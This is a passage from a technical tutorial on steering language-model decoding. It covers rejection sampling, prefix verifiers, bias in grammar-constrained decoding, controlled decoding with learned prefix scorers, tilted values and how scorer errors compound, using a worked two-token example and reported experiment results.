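Checking only the second token uses more tokens and is less faithful to the base sampler. Half of the responses start with B, and each of those takes ten draws on average to reach a good ending. The other half average 1.11 draws, so the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 1.11 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.56 tokens. The base sampler rarely gets from B to a good ending, but the supervisor keeps redrawing until it does, so B stays as common as before.

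The formulas show where the difference comes from. Let $a(y)$ be 1 for a good response and 0 otherwise, and let $Z(y_1)$ be the chance that a second token passes after first token $y_1$. The two distributions are

$$\text{whole response: } \frac{p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1)\,a(y)}{Z} \qquad \text{second token only: } \frac{p(y_1)\,p(y_2 \mid y_1)\,a(y)}{Z(y_1)}$$

The whole-response formula divides every response's probability by the same constant. The other formula divides by 0.9 after A and by 0.1 after B, which boosts responses that start with B ninefold relative to those that start with A. The third method accepts the first token with probability $Z(y_1)$, which cancels this uneven division and restores the 90%.

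### What an attempt cap changes

Real systems limit the number of attempts at each position. With a limit of $m$ attempts, the supervisor rejects all of them with probability $(1-Z)^m$, and the system commits whatever the fallback produces. Otherwise, the committed text follows $p(c)\,a(c)/Z$ exactly.

Suppose the supervisor checks only the second token and may draw it up to three times. All three draws are rejected with probability $0.1^3$ after A and $0.9^3$ after B, so the overall failure rate is 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.729, or 36.5%. Nearly all of these failures start with B. If the fallback commits the last rejected candidate, the success rate is 63.5%. Reducing the failure rate after B to below 1% requires a cap of 44 draws.

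If the fallback restarts the response, every finished response is good, but the cap affects which ones appear:

| Draws allowed for the second token | Finished responses starting with A | Average tokens drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 4.00 |
| 3 | 78.7% | 4.58 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 5.83 |
| Unlimited | 50.0% | 6.56 |

A cap of 1 with restarts is the same as whole-response rejection. Raising the cap makes the supervisor try more draws after a bad start before restarting, which is wasteful here because a fresh response usually does better than another draw after B. Raising the cap also changes the content of the output, which an operator who raises it for reliability may not expect.

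### Coverage

Whole-response rejection was the cheapest unbiased method for two tokens, or nearly so. For long responses it quickly becomes hopeless. Rohatgi and colleagues explain this with two *coverage coefficients*, both of which compare the target distribution $\pi^*$ with the base distribution $\pi$. *Sequence-level coverage* is the largest ratio over whole responses, and *action-level coverage* is the largest ratio for any single next token after any prefix:

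$$C_{\text{seq}} = \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \qquad C_{\text{act}} = \max_{t,\,y_{\le t}} \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Rejecting whole responses takes about $C_{\text{seq}}$ responses to get one that is accepted, whereas rejecting token by token takes at most about $C_{\text{act}}$ draws per token if the value of each prefix is known exactly. A response's ratio is the product of its token ratios, so it can be very large even when each token ratio is small. In the earlier example of random binary digits that must all be zero, each 0 must become twice as likely, so $C_{\text{act}} = 2$, but $C_{\text{seq}} = 2^H$ for a string of $H$ digits.

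A milder constraint has the same problem. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a sampler that writes a, b or c with equal probability at every position, with c forbidden. The action-level coverage is 1.5. Producing 100 permitted letters takes 150 letter draws on average if each c is redrawn, but about $4 \times 10^{17}$ complete strings if whole responses are rejected. Checking one letter at a time does not bias the result here, because every permitted prefix of a given length has the same chance of staying free of c.

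The two-token sampler is a counterexample to Rohatgi and colleagues' claim that $C_{\text{act}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{seq}}$. Its sequence-level coverage is 2, because every good response becomes twice as likely. Its action-level coverage is 10, because after B the good token's probability must rise from 0.1 to 1. The claim holds for the *average* number of draws at each position. The supervised sampler rarely reaches the difficult prefixes, so the average at the second token is 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.

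Checking every token reduces the number of tokens drawn only if the supervisor also scales up its acceptance probabilities. In the two-token sampler, accepting the first token with its raw chance of success took 4 tokens, the same as rejecting whole responses. With 20 digits that must all be zero, a correct first digit still has only a 1 in 524,288 chance of leading to success, so a supervisor that accepted digits with their raw chances of success would draw about 2.1 million digits in total. Scaling up those chances so that the best available digit always passes reduces the total to the earlier figure of 40.

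### Generation with and without a prefix verifier

A supervisor can only do this if it has some measure of how promising a prefix is. Botta and colleagues study the simplest such tool, a verifier that outputs yes or no depending on whether some continuation of a prefix would satisfy the constraint. They prove two results about how hard generation can be without a verifier.

In the first, the task is to write $D$ binary digits containing an even number of ones, and the answer must be a string that the base sampler could produce. The base sampler picks the first $D-1$ digits at random. It then chooses the last digit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. Querying the sampler on any other prefix reveals only that the guess was wrong. Botta and colleagues give a lower bound of $2^{D-1}$ queries on average. Trying the prefixes in random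 order takes about half that many, so their constant is slightly too high, but the growth is still exponential. For 20 digits, a random search averages about 262,000 queries.

Their prefix verifier wouldn't help with this task. It checks prefixes against the constraint but doesn't account for the base sampler. Any prefix shorter than $D$ can be completed to a string with an even number of ones, so the verifier would approve every prefix until the last digit. A useful verifier would also have to account for what the base sampler can write. Grammar checkers have the same limitation, since a continuation can be grammatical even if the model almost never produces it.

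The second result is that finding an acceptable output can be NP-hard even when the base sampler is as simple as a series of coin flips. No known algorithm solves every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly. In the example, each digit records whether to pack one item from a list, and the packed items must have an exact total weight. A finished answer is easy to check by adding up the weights. A prefix verifier makes finding one easy, since the supervisor can try both digits at each position and keep one that passes. But the verifier must then determine whether a partial selection can still reach the total, which is also NP-hard.

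Even a perfect yes-or-no verifier doesn't preserve the base sampler's relative odds. In an example from Botta and colleagues, the base sampler writes random binary digits and the only unacceptable string is all ones. With three digits, each of the seven acceptable strings should have probability 1/7. Token-by-token rejection gives 110 a probability of 1/4 and the others 1/8, because every attempt to write 111 ends up as 110. This bias shrinks as the strings get longer. The bias is much larger in the two-token sampler, since a yes-or-no verifier would approve both A and B.

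### Testing a prefix verifier

Botta and colleagues tested trained verifiers in two experiments, using the backtracking program described earlier rather than plain redraws. In the first, they trained a small language model to write 32-character strings of balanced round and square brackets, then gave it prompts with far more square brackets than the training data. The verifier, trained on 792 strings, was a single linear layer that took the language model's internal activations as input.

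The model's accuracy on prompts chosen because it had made errors on them was 33% without supervision and 92% with up to four backtracks of six tokens each. On 10,000 new prompts from the same unfamiliar distribution, up to four backtracks of four tokens each reduced errors from 462 to 200 under plain sampling, and from 240 to 179 under top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$.

The last figure depends on how the program refills the deleted text. When Botta and colleagues had the model refill those positions by sampling instead of greedily, the top-p error count was 246, no better than without a supervisor. With top-p, the benefit therefore came from the greedy refilling.

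The second experiment was the earlier one in which CodeLlama wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The score was the number of distinct correct test cases divided by the 800 requested.

| Method | Score (± standard error) | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor, best sampling settings | 0.660 ± 0.042 | 38,231 |
| Backtracking, random verifier | 0.663 ± 0.027 | – |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 ± 0.011 | 39,443 |
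| Backtracking, perfect verifier | 0.719 ± 0.022 | – |
| Best of 2 candidates per line | 0.684 ± 0.038 | 39,364 |
| Best of 4 candidates per line | 0.623 ± 0.036 | 65,496 |
| Best of 8 candidates per line | 0.559 ± 0.038 | 122,933 |

This is fairly weak evidence for backtracking, because its lead over the unsupervised model is only a little larger than the standard error of the difference, and the task involves a single function. The decline from best-of-2 to best-of-8 is clearer. It probably happens because always picking the highest-scoring line makes the model repeat itself, and the task counts only distinct test cases. The perfect verifier barely beat the trained one, so better verification wouldn't have helped much here.

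### Bias in grammar-constrained decoding

People most often use token-by-token checking to force a model's output into a required format, such as JSON or a database query. *Locally constrained decoding* does this by masking every next token that would immediately break the format. It has the same bias as checking only the second token of the two-token sampler.

Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, so the supervisor has no reason to object, but the model then has no good way to continue. Whole-response rejection would have discarded this attempt.

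A sharp drop in $Z$, the total probability of the permitted next tokens, is a warning sign. $Z$ drops after "mortg" because the model puts most of its probability on tokens that finish the word, which the constraint forbids. The product of the $Z$ values along a response is exactly the factor needed to correct the bias. In the two-token sampler, a good response has weight 0.9 if it starts with A and 0.1 if it starts with B.

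*Population resampling*, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, uses these weights. The program writes many responses in parallel, copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. If it starts with 500 responses of each kind, choosing 1,000 new ones in proportion to their weights gives about 900 that start with A. The correction is rougher when there are few responses.

### Adaptive weighted rejection sampling

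Masking gives the exact value of $Z$, but rejection sampling, which is usually faster, doesn't. The obvious estimate, 1 divided by the number of draws, is too high on average. When $Z = 0.5$, this estimate averages 0.69.

Lipkin and colleagues solve this with *adaptive weighted rejection sampling*. As described earlier, their sampler deletes each rejected token from the vocabulary before redrawing. To estimate $Z$, it does the following:

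1. Redraw until a token passes, and commit that token.
2. Add up the original probabilities of the tokens rejected so far, and call the sum $\psi$.
3. Without restoring the deleted tokens, continue until a second token passes. This token only serves the estimate.
4. Let $n$ be the number of rejections in both rounds, and estimate $Z$ as $(1-\psi)/(n+1)$.

Suppose the only forbidden token has probability 0.705, so that $Z = 0.295$. In 8.7% of cases the sampler never draws the token, and the estimate is 1. In 20.8% of cases it first draws the token in the second round, and the estimate is 0.5. In the remaining 70.5% it draws the token in the first round, and the estimate is 0.295/2, or about 0.148. Individual estimates are poor, but their average is exactly 0.295, which is enough for population resampling to remain valid.

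The tests used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on five tasks. The table gives accuracy for four of them and, for molecule design, a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1.

| Task | No supervisor | Local constraint | Constraint with population resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 |
| JSON | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 |
| Formal statements of a goal | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 |
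| Molecule design | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 |

Correcting the bias helped on the first three tasks, where the checker sometimes approves a prefix that has no valid ending. On the last two, the checker approves a prefix only if a valid ending exists, and the correction made no real difference to the scores. The scores measure whether outputs are correct, not whether their relative probabilities are, so some bias may remain under the local constraint without affecting the scores.

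Full masking was fast enough to test only on pattern matching. On that task, local rejection took 0.13 seconds per example and masking took 6.91, so rejection was about 50 times faster with no loss of accuracy. Rejection typically checked only two or three tokens per position.

On database queries, population resampling took 5.33 seconds per example, compared with 1.07 for the local constraint alone. Whole-response rejection, which wrote ten complete queries and discarded the invalid ones, was nearly as accurate as population resampling, scoring 0.600, and took about half as long, at 2.76 seconds. On formal goals it did much worse than population resampling, scoring 0.205 compared with 0.528.

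### Taking the length limit into account

Under local constraints, a response can also obey the format at every token and still reach the length limit before it is complete. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening new brackets in a JSON object and never closes them. Their *globally constrained decoding* blocks any token after which the text can no longer reach a valid ending within the remaining length.

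The method represents the format as a finite automaton, a diagram of states connected by permitted tokens. It works backward through the diagram to find the states from which an ending is still reachable with the tokens left. On a set of tool-calling tasks in JSON, this raised the share of valid outputs from about 95% to 100%. Generation took 1.10 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, compared with 1.08 times for local constraints.

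The length-aware check still only allows or rejects each token, so it would leave the two-token sampler's first token at 50% A. A second version therefore multiplies each token's probability by an estimate of the chance that the rest of the response will satisfy the constraint. The same correction restored 90% in the two-token sampler. The estimate comes from a hidden Markov model trained to imitate the language model. This model is much simpler, so the chance of a valid ending is easy to compute.

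With 16 responses in the population, this version reached 71.6% accuracy on the JSON tasks, against 69.7% for local constraints. With a single response, the two were almost equal (66.5% and 66.4%). The hidden Markov model used for these results made generation about ten times slower than unconstrained sampling. A smaller one made it about three times slower and reached 71.5% with 16 responses, so Dang and colleagues got most of the improvement from a rather crude estimate of each prefix's chances of success.

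## Controlled decoding: steering by the value of a prefix

Dang and colleagues' second method multiplied each token's probability by the estimated chance of a valid ending. Controlled decoding does something similar for any numerical reward, such as a score for helpfulness. A second model, called the *prefix scorer*, estimates the reward the finished response will get after each possible continuation. The supervisor favours continuations with higher estimates.

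### The objective and the rule that solves it

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, give a reward $r(x, y)$ only to the finished response, as in the decision process described earlier. The *prefix value* is the expected final reward if the base sampler completes the prefix without further intervention:

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\left[\,r(x, y) \mid s\,\right]$$

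In the two-token sampler it is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B.

Suppose the supervisor replaces the base distribution $p$ for the next token with another distribution $q$. The *advantage* of $q$ is the resulting change in expected value:

$$A(q) = \sum_v q(v)\,V(s, v) - V(s)$$

The base distribution has zero advantage, since the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later. Mudgal and colleagues want a high advantage without moving far from the base sampler, so they subtract the KL divergence for that token:

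$$J(q) = \lambda A(q) - D(q \,\|\, p)$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the reward counts. To find the best $q$, we can reuse the fine-tuning calculation from the previous section with $\lambda V$ in place of the reward. Let $Z = \sum_v p(v)\,e^{\lambda V(s,v)}$ and $q^*(v) = p(v)\,e^{\lambda V(s,v)}/Z$. Then

$$J(q) = \log Z - \lambda V(s) - D(q \,\|\, q^*)$$

As before, the maximum is at $q = q^*$. The best rule therefore multiplies each base probability by $e^{\lambda V}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

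For the first token of the two-token sampler at $\lambda = 1$, the weights are $e^{0.9} = 2.46$ for A and $e^{0.1} = 1.11$ for B, so A has probability 0.690. The advantage is 0.152 and the KL divergence is 0.074. At $\lambda = 5$, the probability of A rises to 0.982.

### Training the prefix scorer

A real model has too many possible endings to average over, so the prefix value has to be learned. Mudgal and colleagues train a scorer $V_\theta$ in two ways.

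The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts an earlier method for steering text, *FUDGE* (2021). The base sampler writes a complete response, the reward function scores it, and that one score becomes the training target for every prefix of the response. The loss is the squared error

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y)\right)^2$$

Each target is noisy. In the two-token sampler, the prefix A has target 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise. But the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0.9, which is the prefix value.

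CD-Q uses the fact that the value of an unfinished prefix is the average value one token later. Its target, known as a Bellman target, is

$$\sum_v p(v \mid s)\,V_\theta(s, v)$$

for an unfinished prefix and the actual reward for a finished response. The scorer's own estimates appear in the target, but each training step treats the target as a fixed number. Once the scorer has learned that "A, good" is worth 1 and "A, bad" is worth 0, the target for A is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The target for the prompt then becomes 0.5, so information about rewards spreads backward from the endings.

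| | CD-FUDGE | CD-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Training responses | Drawn from the base sampler | From any source, with rewards |
| Access to the base model | Enough to draw responses | Next-token probabilities at every training prefix |
| Target for an unfinished prefix | The final reward of that response | The average of the scorer's own estimates one token later |
| Likely source of error | Noisy targets | Wrong estimates that feed into other targets |

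The values CD-FUDGE learns depend on where its training responses come from. If it were trained only on good responses, it would learn a value of 1 after both A and B. CD-Q would still weight the endings by the base sampler's probabilities, but it would have to estimate the value of "B, bad" without having been trained on it. Mudgal and colleagues prove that CD-FUDGE training converges under regularity conditions, and they cite a convergence proof for a modified version of CD-Q.

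### Steering by token and by block

*Tokenwise sampling* applies the rule directly. The program adds $\lambda V_\theta$ to the base model's logits and samples from the result, which requires a value for every token in the vocabulary. To reduce computation, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the base model's top $k$ tokens. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) also scores only the top $k$, and gives every other token the value of the current prefix so that it can still be sampled.

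*Blockwise best-of-K* is a selector with no $\lambda$. It chooses among $K$ blocks of $M$ tokens by their prefix values and repeats this until a committed block ends the response. If the block is the whole response, this is ordinary best-of-K.

With $K = 4$ and one-token blocks, the two-token sampler starts with A unless all four candidates are B, so it starts with A 93.8% of the time. It then picks a good second token almost always after A and 34% of the time after B, for an overall success rate of 95.9%. Choosing the best of four complete responses also draws eight tokens but succeeds 93.8% of the time.

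The KL divergence of one best-of-K choice is at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$. Mudgal and colleagues multiply this bound by the number of blocks. For $K = 4$, the bound is 1.386 − 0.75 = 0.636 per block, or 6.36 for ten blocks. For best-of-4 over whole responses, the bound is 0.636 regardless of response length.

The bound can be loose when there are few distinct candidates. For the two-token example above, it gives 1.27, while the true divergence is 0.57. Mudgal and colleagues mostly looked at divergences below 10 because they expected the model to overfit the reward beyond that. With $K = 4$, the bound exceeds 10 at the sixteenth block.

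### What the experiments found

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as the base sampler in most experiments, and fine-tuned the scorer from the same model. They compared controlled decoding with best-of-K and with fine-tuning the base model using PPO, DPO or IPO. For dialogue and summaries, they used a much larger PaLM 2 model to measure how often each method's response beat the base sampler's.

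| Task | Reward | Blockwise CD-Q against best-of-K | Blockwise CD-Q against fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies on Reddit conversations | Logarithm of the length divided by 1,024 | About equal, with $K = 6$ instead of 50 | Better than PPO, DPO and IPO |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Model trained on human preferences | Worse | Much better than PPO and IPO |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Model trained on human preferences | Worse | Better than IPO |

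The claim that blockwise decoding matches best-of-K with "up to 10x smaller K" is based on the first row, where the factor is about eight. Length is also an unusually easy reward because it can be measured without error. The match is plausible because the KL bounds are close, at 2.88 for three blocks with $K = 6$ and 2.93 for best-of-50. Blockwise decoding can also start showing text after the first block, whereas best-of-K has to finish all the responses first.

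Tokenwise sampling beat the fine-tuning methods on length but hardly improved dialogue. Blockwise CD-FUDGE was much worse than blockwise CD-Q on length, probably because its predictions were noisier. On dialogue test data, both scorers picked the response that people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from and 50% for random guessing. This lower accuracy may be why blockwise decoding fell short of best-of-K, which ranks finished responses with the reward model itself.

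Mudgal and colleagues found that larger blocks worked better, up to 32 tokens, the largest size they tested. Starting from a DPO-trained model also helped. On dialogue, the DPO model with $K = 8$ did about as well as the original model with $K = 32$ at the same divergence. However, the DPO model did about as well with ordinary best-of-4 as with blockwise best-of-4.

The scorer also worked on larger PaLM 2 models without retraining. Although a prefix's value depends on the sampler that completes it, blockwise selection only requires the scorer to rank candidates correctly, and a good start for one model is probably a good start for a similar one. Liu and colleagues found the same with Llama models. A scorer trained on a 3-billion-parameter model's responses improved the reward by 11.5 to 12.8 points on models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

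### Three values for the same prefix

Papers on controlled decoding use the word "value" for different quantities. Besides the prefix value, which is a mean reward, there is the *tilted value*

$$W(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\left[\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)} \mid s\,\right]$$

and the *best achievable reward*, which is the highest reward of any possible completion. Rohatgi and colleagues warn against confusing these last two.

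Here is how each value affects the choice of first token in the two-token sampler. The mean reward and the best achievable reward each enter the rule above as $V$ in $e^{\lambda V}$. The tilted value multiplies the base probability directly because it already contains the exponential.

| Value | After A | After B | Probability of A at $\lambda = 1$ | Probability of A at $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
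| Mean reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.982 |
| Tilted value | 2.55 at $\lambda = 1$; 133.7 at $\lambda = 5$ | 1.17 at $\lambda = 1$; 15.7 at $\lambda = 5$ | 0.685 | 0.895 |
| Best achievable reward | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best achievable reward is the same for A and B, because a good ending is possible after either. Botta and colleagues' yes-or-no verifier outputs this quantity for a constraint, so it would approve both.

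The *soft value*, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log W(s)$, puts the tilted value on the same scale as the reward. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it lies between the mean reward and the best achievable reward. It approaches the mean as $\lambda$ goes to zero and the best as $\lambda$ grows. After B, these limits are 0.1 and 1, and the soft value is 0.159 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.551 at $\lambda = 5$. The gap between the soft values of A and B shrinks as $\lambda$ grows, but the rule multiplies the gap by $\lambda$, and the product levels off at $\log 9$. A's probability therefore approaches 0.9, the same as when the supervisor rejects every bad response and starts again.

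### Testing the claim of optimality

Mudgal and colleagues say that tokenwise controlled decoding provably samples from a solution to the reinforcement-learning objective. This is true for the objective $J$ above if the scorer is exact. The next section covers inexact scorers. But $J$ covers one token at a time, while fine-tuning usually maximizes the expected reward of the whole response minus its KL divergence from the base sampler. The two objectives have different solutions. In the table, at $\lambda = 5$, the whole-response optimum starts with A 89.5% of the time, and controlled decoding does so 98.2% of the time.

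The reason is that the prefix value assumes that nobody will intervene later, although the supervisor is going to steer the next token too. At $\lambda = 5$, the consequences are large:

| At $\lambda = 5$ | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Success rate once the supervisor steers the second token | 0.999 | 0.943 |
| KL divergence of steering the second token | 0.10 | 1.96 |
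| Success rate minus KL divergence divided by $\lambda$ | 0.979 | 0.551 |

B's prefix value greatly understates its prospects, because the supervisor can usually rescue it, though only by departing far from the base sampler. The last row, which is the soft value, accounts for both the chance of rescue and the size of that departure. There A leads by 0.43 instead of 0.8, so the optimal rule favours A less.

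Because of the chain rule, penalizing KL divergence at each token isn't a mistake in itself. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) adds the condition that the token and whole-response divergences must use the same next-token probabilities and the same distribution over finished responses. $J$ is flawed because it penalizes divergence only at the current token and values the future as if later tokens carried no penalty.

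How much this matters depends on $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, controlled decoding is almost optimal for the whole response in this example. At $\lambda = 5$, it succeeds 99.8% of the time with a KL divergence of 0.737, while the whole-response rule can reach the same success rate with 0.680. In the limit of large $\lambda$, controlled decoding always writes "A, good" and has a divergence of 0.799, while the whole-response rule still sometimes writes "B, good" and has a divergence of only 0.693.

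The tilted value corrects this. The supervisor picks each token with probability

$$q(v \mid s) = p(v \mid s)\,\frac{W(s, v)}{W(s)}$$

When we multiply these probabilities along a response, every intermediate $W$ cancels, leaving $p(y \mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}/W(x)$, the whole-response optimum. The tilted value is also an average over unsupervised completions, so a scorer can learn it from the same data as before.

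If the reward is always 0 or 1, no new scorer is needed at all, because

$$W(s) = 1 + V(s)\,(e^\lambda - 1)$$

If a scorer has learned to predict the mean reward, this formula converts its prediction into the tilted value. When the reward has more than two levels, the mean isn't enough, because two prefixes with the same mean reward can have different tilted values.

Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their tokenwise formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind the usual fine-tuning methods. They still compare all the methods on whole-response reward and KL divergence, which makes the comparison harder for their own method. The optimality theorem also doesn't cover blockwise best-of-K, which gave their best results and which they say was not designed to solve the whole-response problem.

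### Replacing the mean reward

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the choice of value can make controlled decoding fail. In its example, the sampler first goes left or right. Going left always earns 0.1. After going right, the base sampler earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, for a mean of 0.05. As $\lambda$ grows, controlled decoding settles on the left branch and earns 0.1, while the whole-response optimum goes right and then steers to the reward of 1. If the base sampler is equally likely to go either way, then at $\lambda = 5$ controlled decoding goes left 56% of the time, while the optimum goes right 84% of the time.

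They also claim that controlled decoding has the higher KL divergence if the base sampler rarely goes left. Their formula for the optimal rule includes the choice of the right branch but omits the choice of the 5% outcome, which adds $\log 20$, or about 3.0. With that term included, the claim holds only if the base sampler goes left less than one time in 21.

Q♯ learns the whole distribution of final rewards after a prefix and calculates the tilted value from it, so one scorer works for every $\lambda$. For training data, the steered sampler writes a response up to a random point, and the base sampler finishes it alone. The targets then come from unsupervised completions, as the formula for $W$ requires, but the prefixes are ones that the steered sampler reaches.

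Zhou and colleagues tested Q♯ on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and on MATH, using a 1-billion-parameter scorer to steer models with 8 billion parameters:

| Base sampler and test | No supervisor | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL divergence, controlled decoding | KL divergence, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
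| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The differences in accuracy are small and may have little to do with the tilted value, because Q♯ also uses a different training loss and a second round of data, each of which added about one or two points in separate tests. The difference in KL divergence is more informative. With the mean reward, the ratio of two tokens' weights is $e^{\lambda(V_1 - V_2)}$, which has no upper limit, whereas for rewards of 0 or 1 the tilted ratio never exceeds $V_1/V_2$. If two tokens have values of 0.6 and 0.5, then at $\lambda = 50$ controlled decoding multiplies the odds of the better one by 148, while the tilted rule multiplies them by 1.2. Zhou and colleagues found that the divergence of controlled decoding rose so quickly with $\lambda$ that accuracy eventually fell below that of the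 unsupervised model.

The mean reward was a good enough guide on another task, in which the model had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a given endpoint. Ordinary training had taught it to pick a random arm and follow it. Controlled decoding and Q♯ both achieved nearly perfect accuracy, while the fine-tuning methods did no better than choosing an arm at random. A wrong arm almost never leads to the goal and the right one almost always does, so any reasonable estimate of the mean reward distinguishes them.

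### Retraining on steered text

Liu and colleagues address the assumption of no later intervention more directly. They train a scorer on the base sampler's responses, use it to steer new responses, and train the scorer again on those. Each round draws four responses per prompt, and they found that two rounds were mostly enough. On multi-turn dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the steered response to the base sampler's in 77.5% of comparisons, compared with 64.9% for FUDGE and 72.5% for DPO. They estimate that training took eight times as much computation as FUDGE and half as much as DPO.

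The new training targets are the rewards of the steered responses, with nothing subtracted for KL divergence. In the two-token sampler at $\lambda = 5$, this overcorrects. The second-round scorer would learn values of 0.999 after A and 0.943 after B, and with the original base sampler as the reference, A's probability would drop from 0.982 to 0.570. The success rate would fall from 99.8% in the first round to 97.5%, and the KL divergence would rise from 0.737 to 0.909.

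Liu and colleagues measured better trade-offs between reward and KL divergence than the older methods gave, so the problem may be less serious on real tasks. They also used their scorer for a blockwise beam search that ignores KL divergence, where it makes sense to estimate the expected reward under later steering. In that setting, the second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1 on dialogue but only from 4.25 to 4.3 on summaries.

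### Several rewards and several models

One practical advantage of the mean reward over the tilted value is that it is additive. The prefix value of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their prefix values, so an operator can train one scorer per reward and change the weights at any time. When steering for helpful and harmless dialogue also made replies longer, Mudgal and colleagues added a negative weight on length, which brought replies back to normal length but gave up some of the improvement in quality. Tilted values don't combine this way, because the average of a product of exponentials is generally different from the product of their averages.

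Someone still has to choose the weights. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each decoding step as a game in which the supervisor maximises the value of whichever objective has the lowest value. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives the trade-off between reward and cost from a safety constraint and passes the combined score to any of the usual decoding rules.

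*Collab* steers by choosing among several models. At every position, each model proposes ten tokens. For each token, the supervisor estimates the final reward if the model that proposed it wrote the rest of the response, then subtracts a penalty for that model's KL divergence from a reference model. The supervisor commits the token with the highest result. The estimate has the same flaw as the prefix value, since it assumes that one model will finish the response when the supervisor may switch models at the next token.

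Collab reports an average reward up to 1.56 times that of earlier decoding methods and a GPT-4 "win-tie" rate of up to 71.89%. In the full results, the win-tie rates range from 50% to 73.75%. Ties count in Collab's favour, so at 50% it lost outright half the time. Two similar models worked poorly together, so the benefit depends on combining models with different strengths.

### A threshold instead of an exponential

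*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original prefix value but replaces the exponential rule with a filter. The reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. The supervisor forbids every token whose prefix value is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative odds of the remaining tokens unchanged. The exponential rule changes the relative odds of any two tokens with different values, even if both are safe.

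This makes it possible to limit unnecessary interventions, meaning cases where the filter would have blocked a response that was going to be safe anyway. If the base sampler is safe with probability $p$ on a given prompt and the prefix values are exact, the filter disrupts at most a fraction

$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

of the safe responses. (For a mixture of prompts, Einbinder and colleagues average the second factor.) Treating "good" as safe in the two-token sampler, a threshold just above 0.1 forbids B. One in ten good responses starts with B, and the bound is 11%, so it is nearly tight here.

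Einbinder and colleagues say that a lower threshold keeps the output closer to the base model, which is true for a single token but not always for a whole response. At $c = 0.2$, the supervised sampler always writes "A, good", with a KL divergence of 0.799 from the base model. At $c = 0.05$, it allows B and then forbids the bad ending, which is the same as checking only the second token. The divergence rises to 1.204, even though the filter no longer blocks any good response.

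The bound also requires exact prefix values, which no trained scorer provides. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate set of safe responses to choose the threshold, so that the estimated values for safe text rarely fall below it.

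## When the value estimate is wrong: growing errors and backtracking

Trained scorers are inexact, so the guarantees for controlled decoding hold only approximately in practice. Even 10% errors in the scores can accumulate over a long response until the output distribution barely overlaps with the target.

### How a small error grows

Rohatgi and colleagues demonstrate this with the earlier sampler that writes a, b or c with equal probability and must avoid c. With exact values, the supervisor would write a and b equally often. Suppose instead that the scorer overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of $1+\epsilon$ and is right about all the others. The supervisor picks each letter in proportion to its base probability times its estimated value, so it writes a with probability

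$$\frac{1+\epsilon}{2+\epsilon}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.524 instead of 0.5, a difference too small to notice in a single letter. But the expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length of the response, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length. The last column below gives the total variation distance from the target, using a normal approximation.

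| Length | Surplus of a's | Standard deviation | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 238 | 50 | 0.98 |

When responses are 10,000 letters long, counting the a's almost always distinguishes a supervised response from one drawn from the target. Every response still avoids c, so an operator who measured only the success rate would see nothing wrong.

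The estimates in this example are inconsistent. A prefix's value should equal the average value one letter later, but for a prefix ending in b that average is 5% higher than the prefix's own estimate. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that errors do not grow with length if the estimates are consistent, meaning that they are the exact values for some other reward. Training a scorer by regression on final rewards doesn't guarantee consistency.

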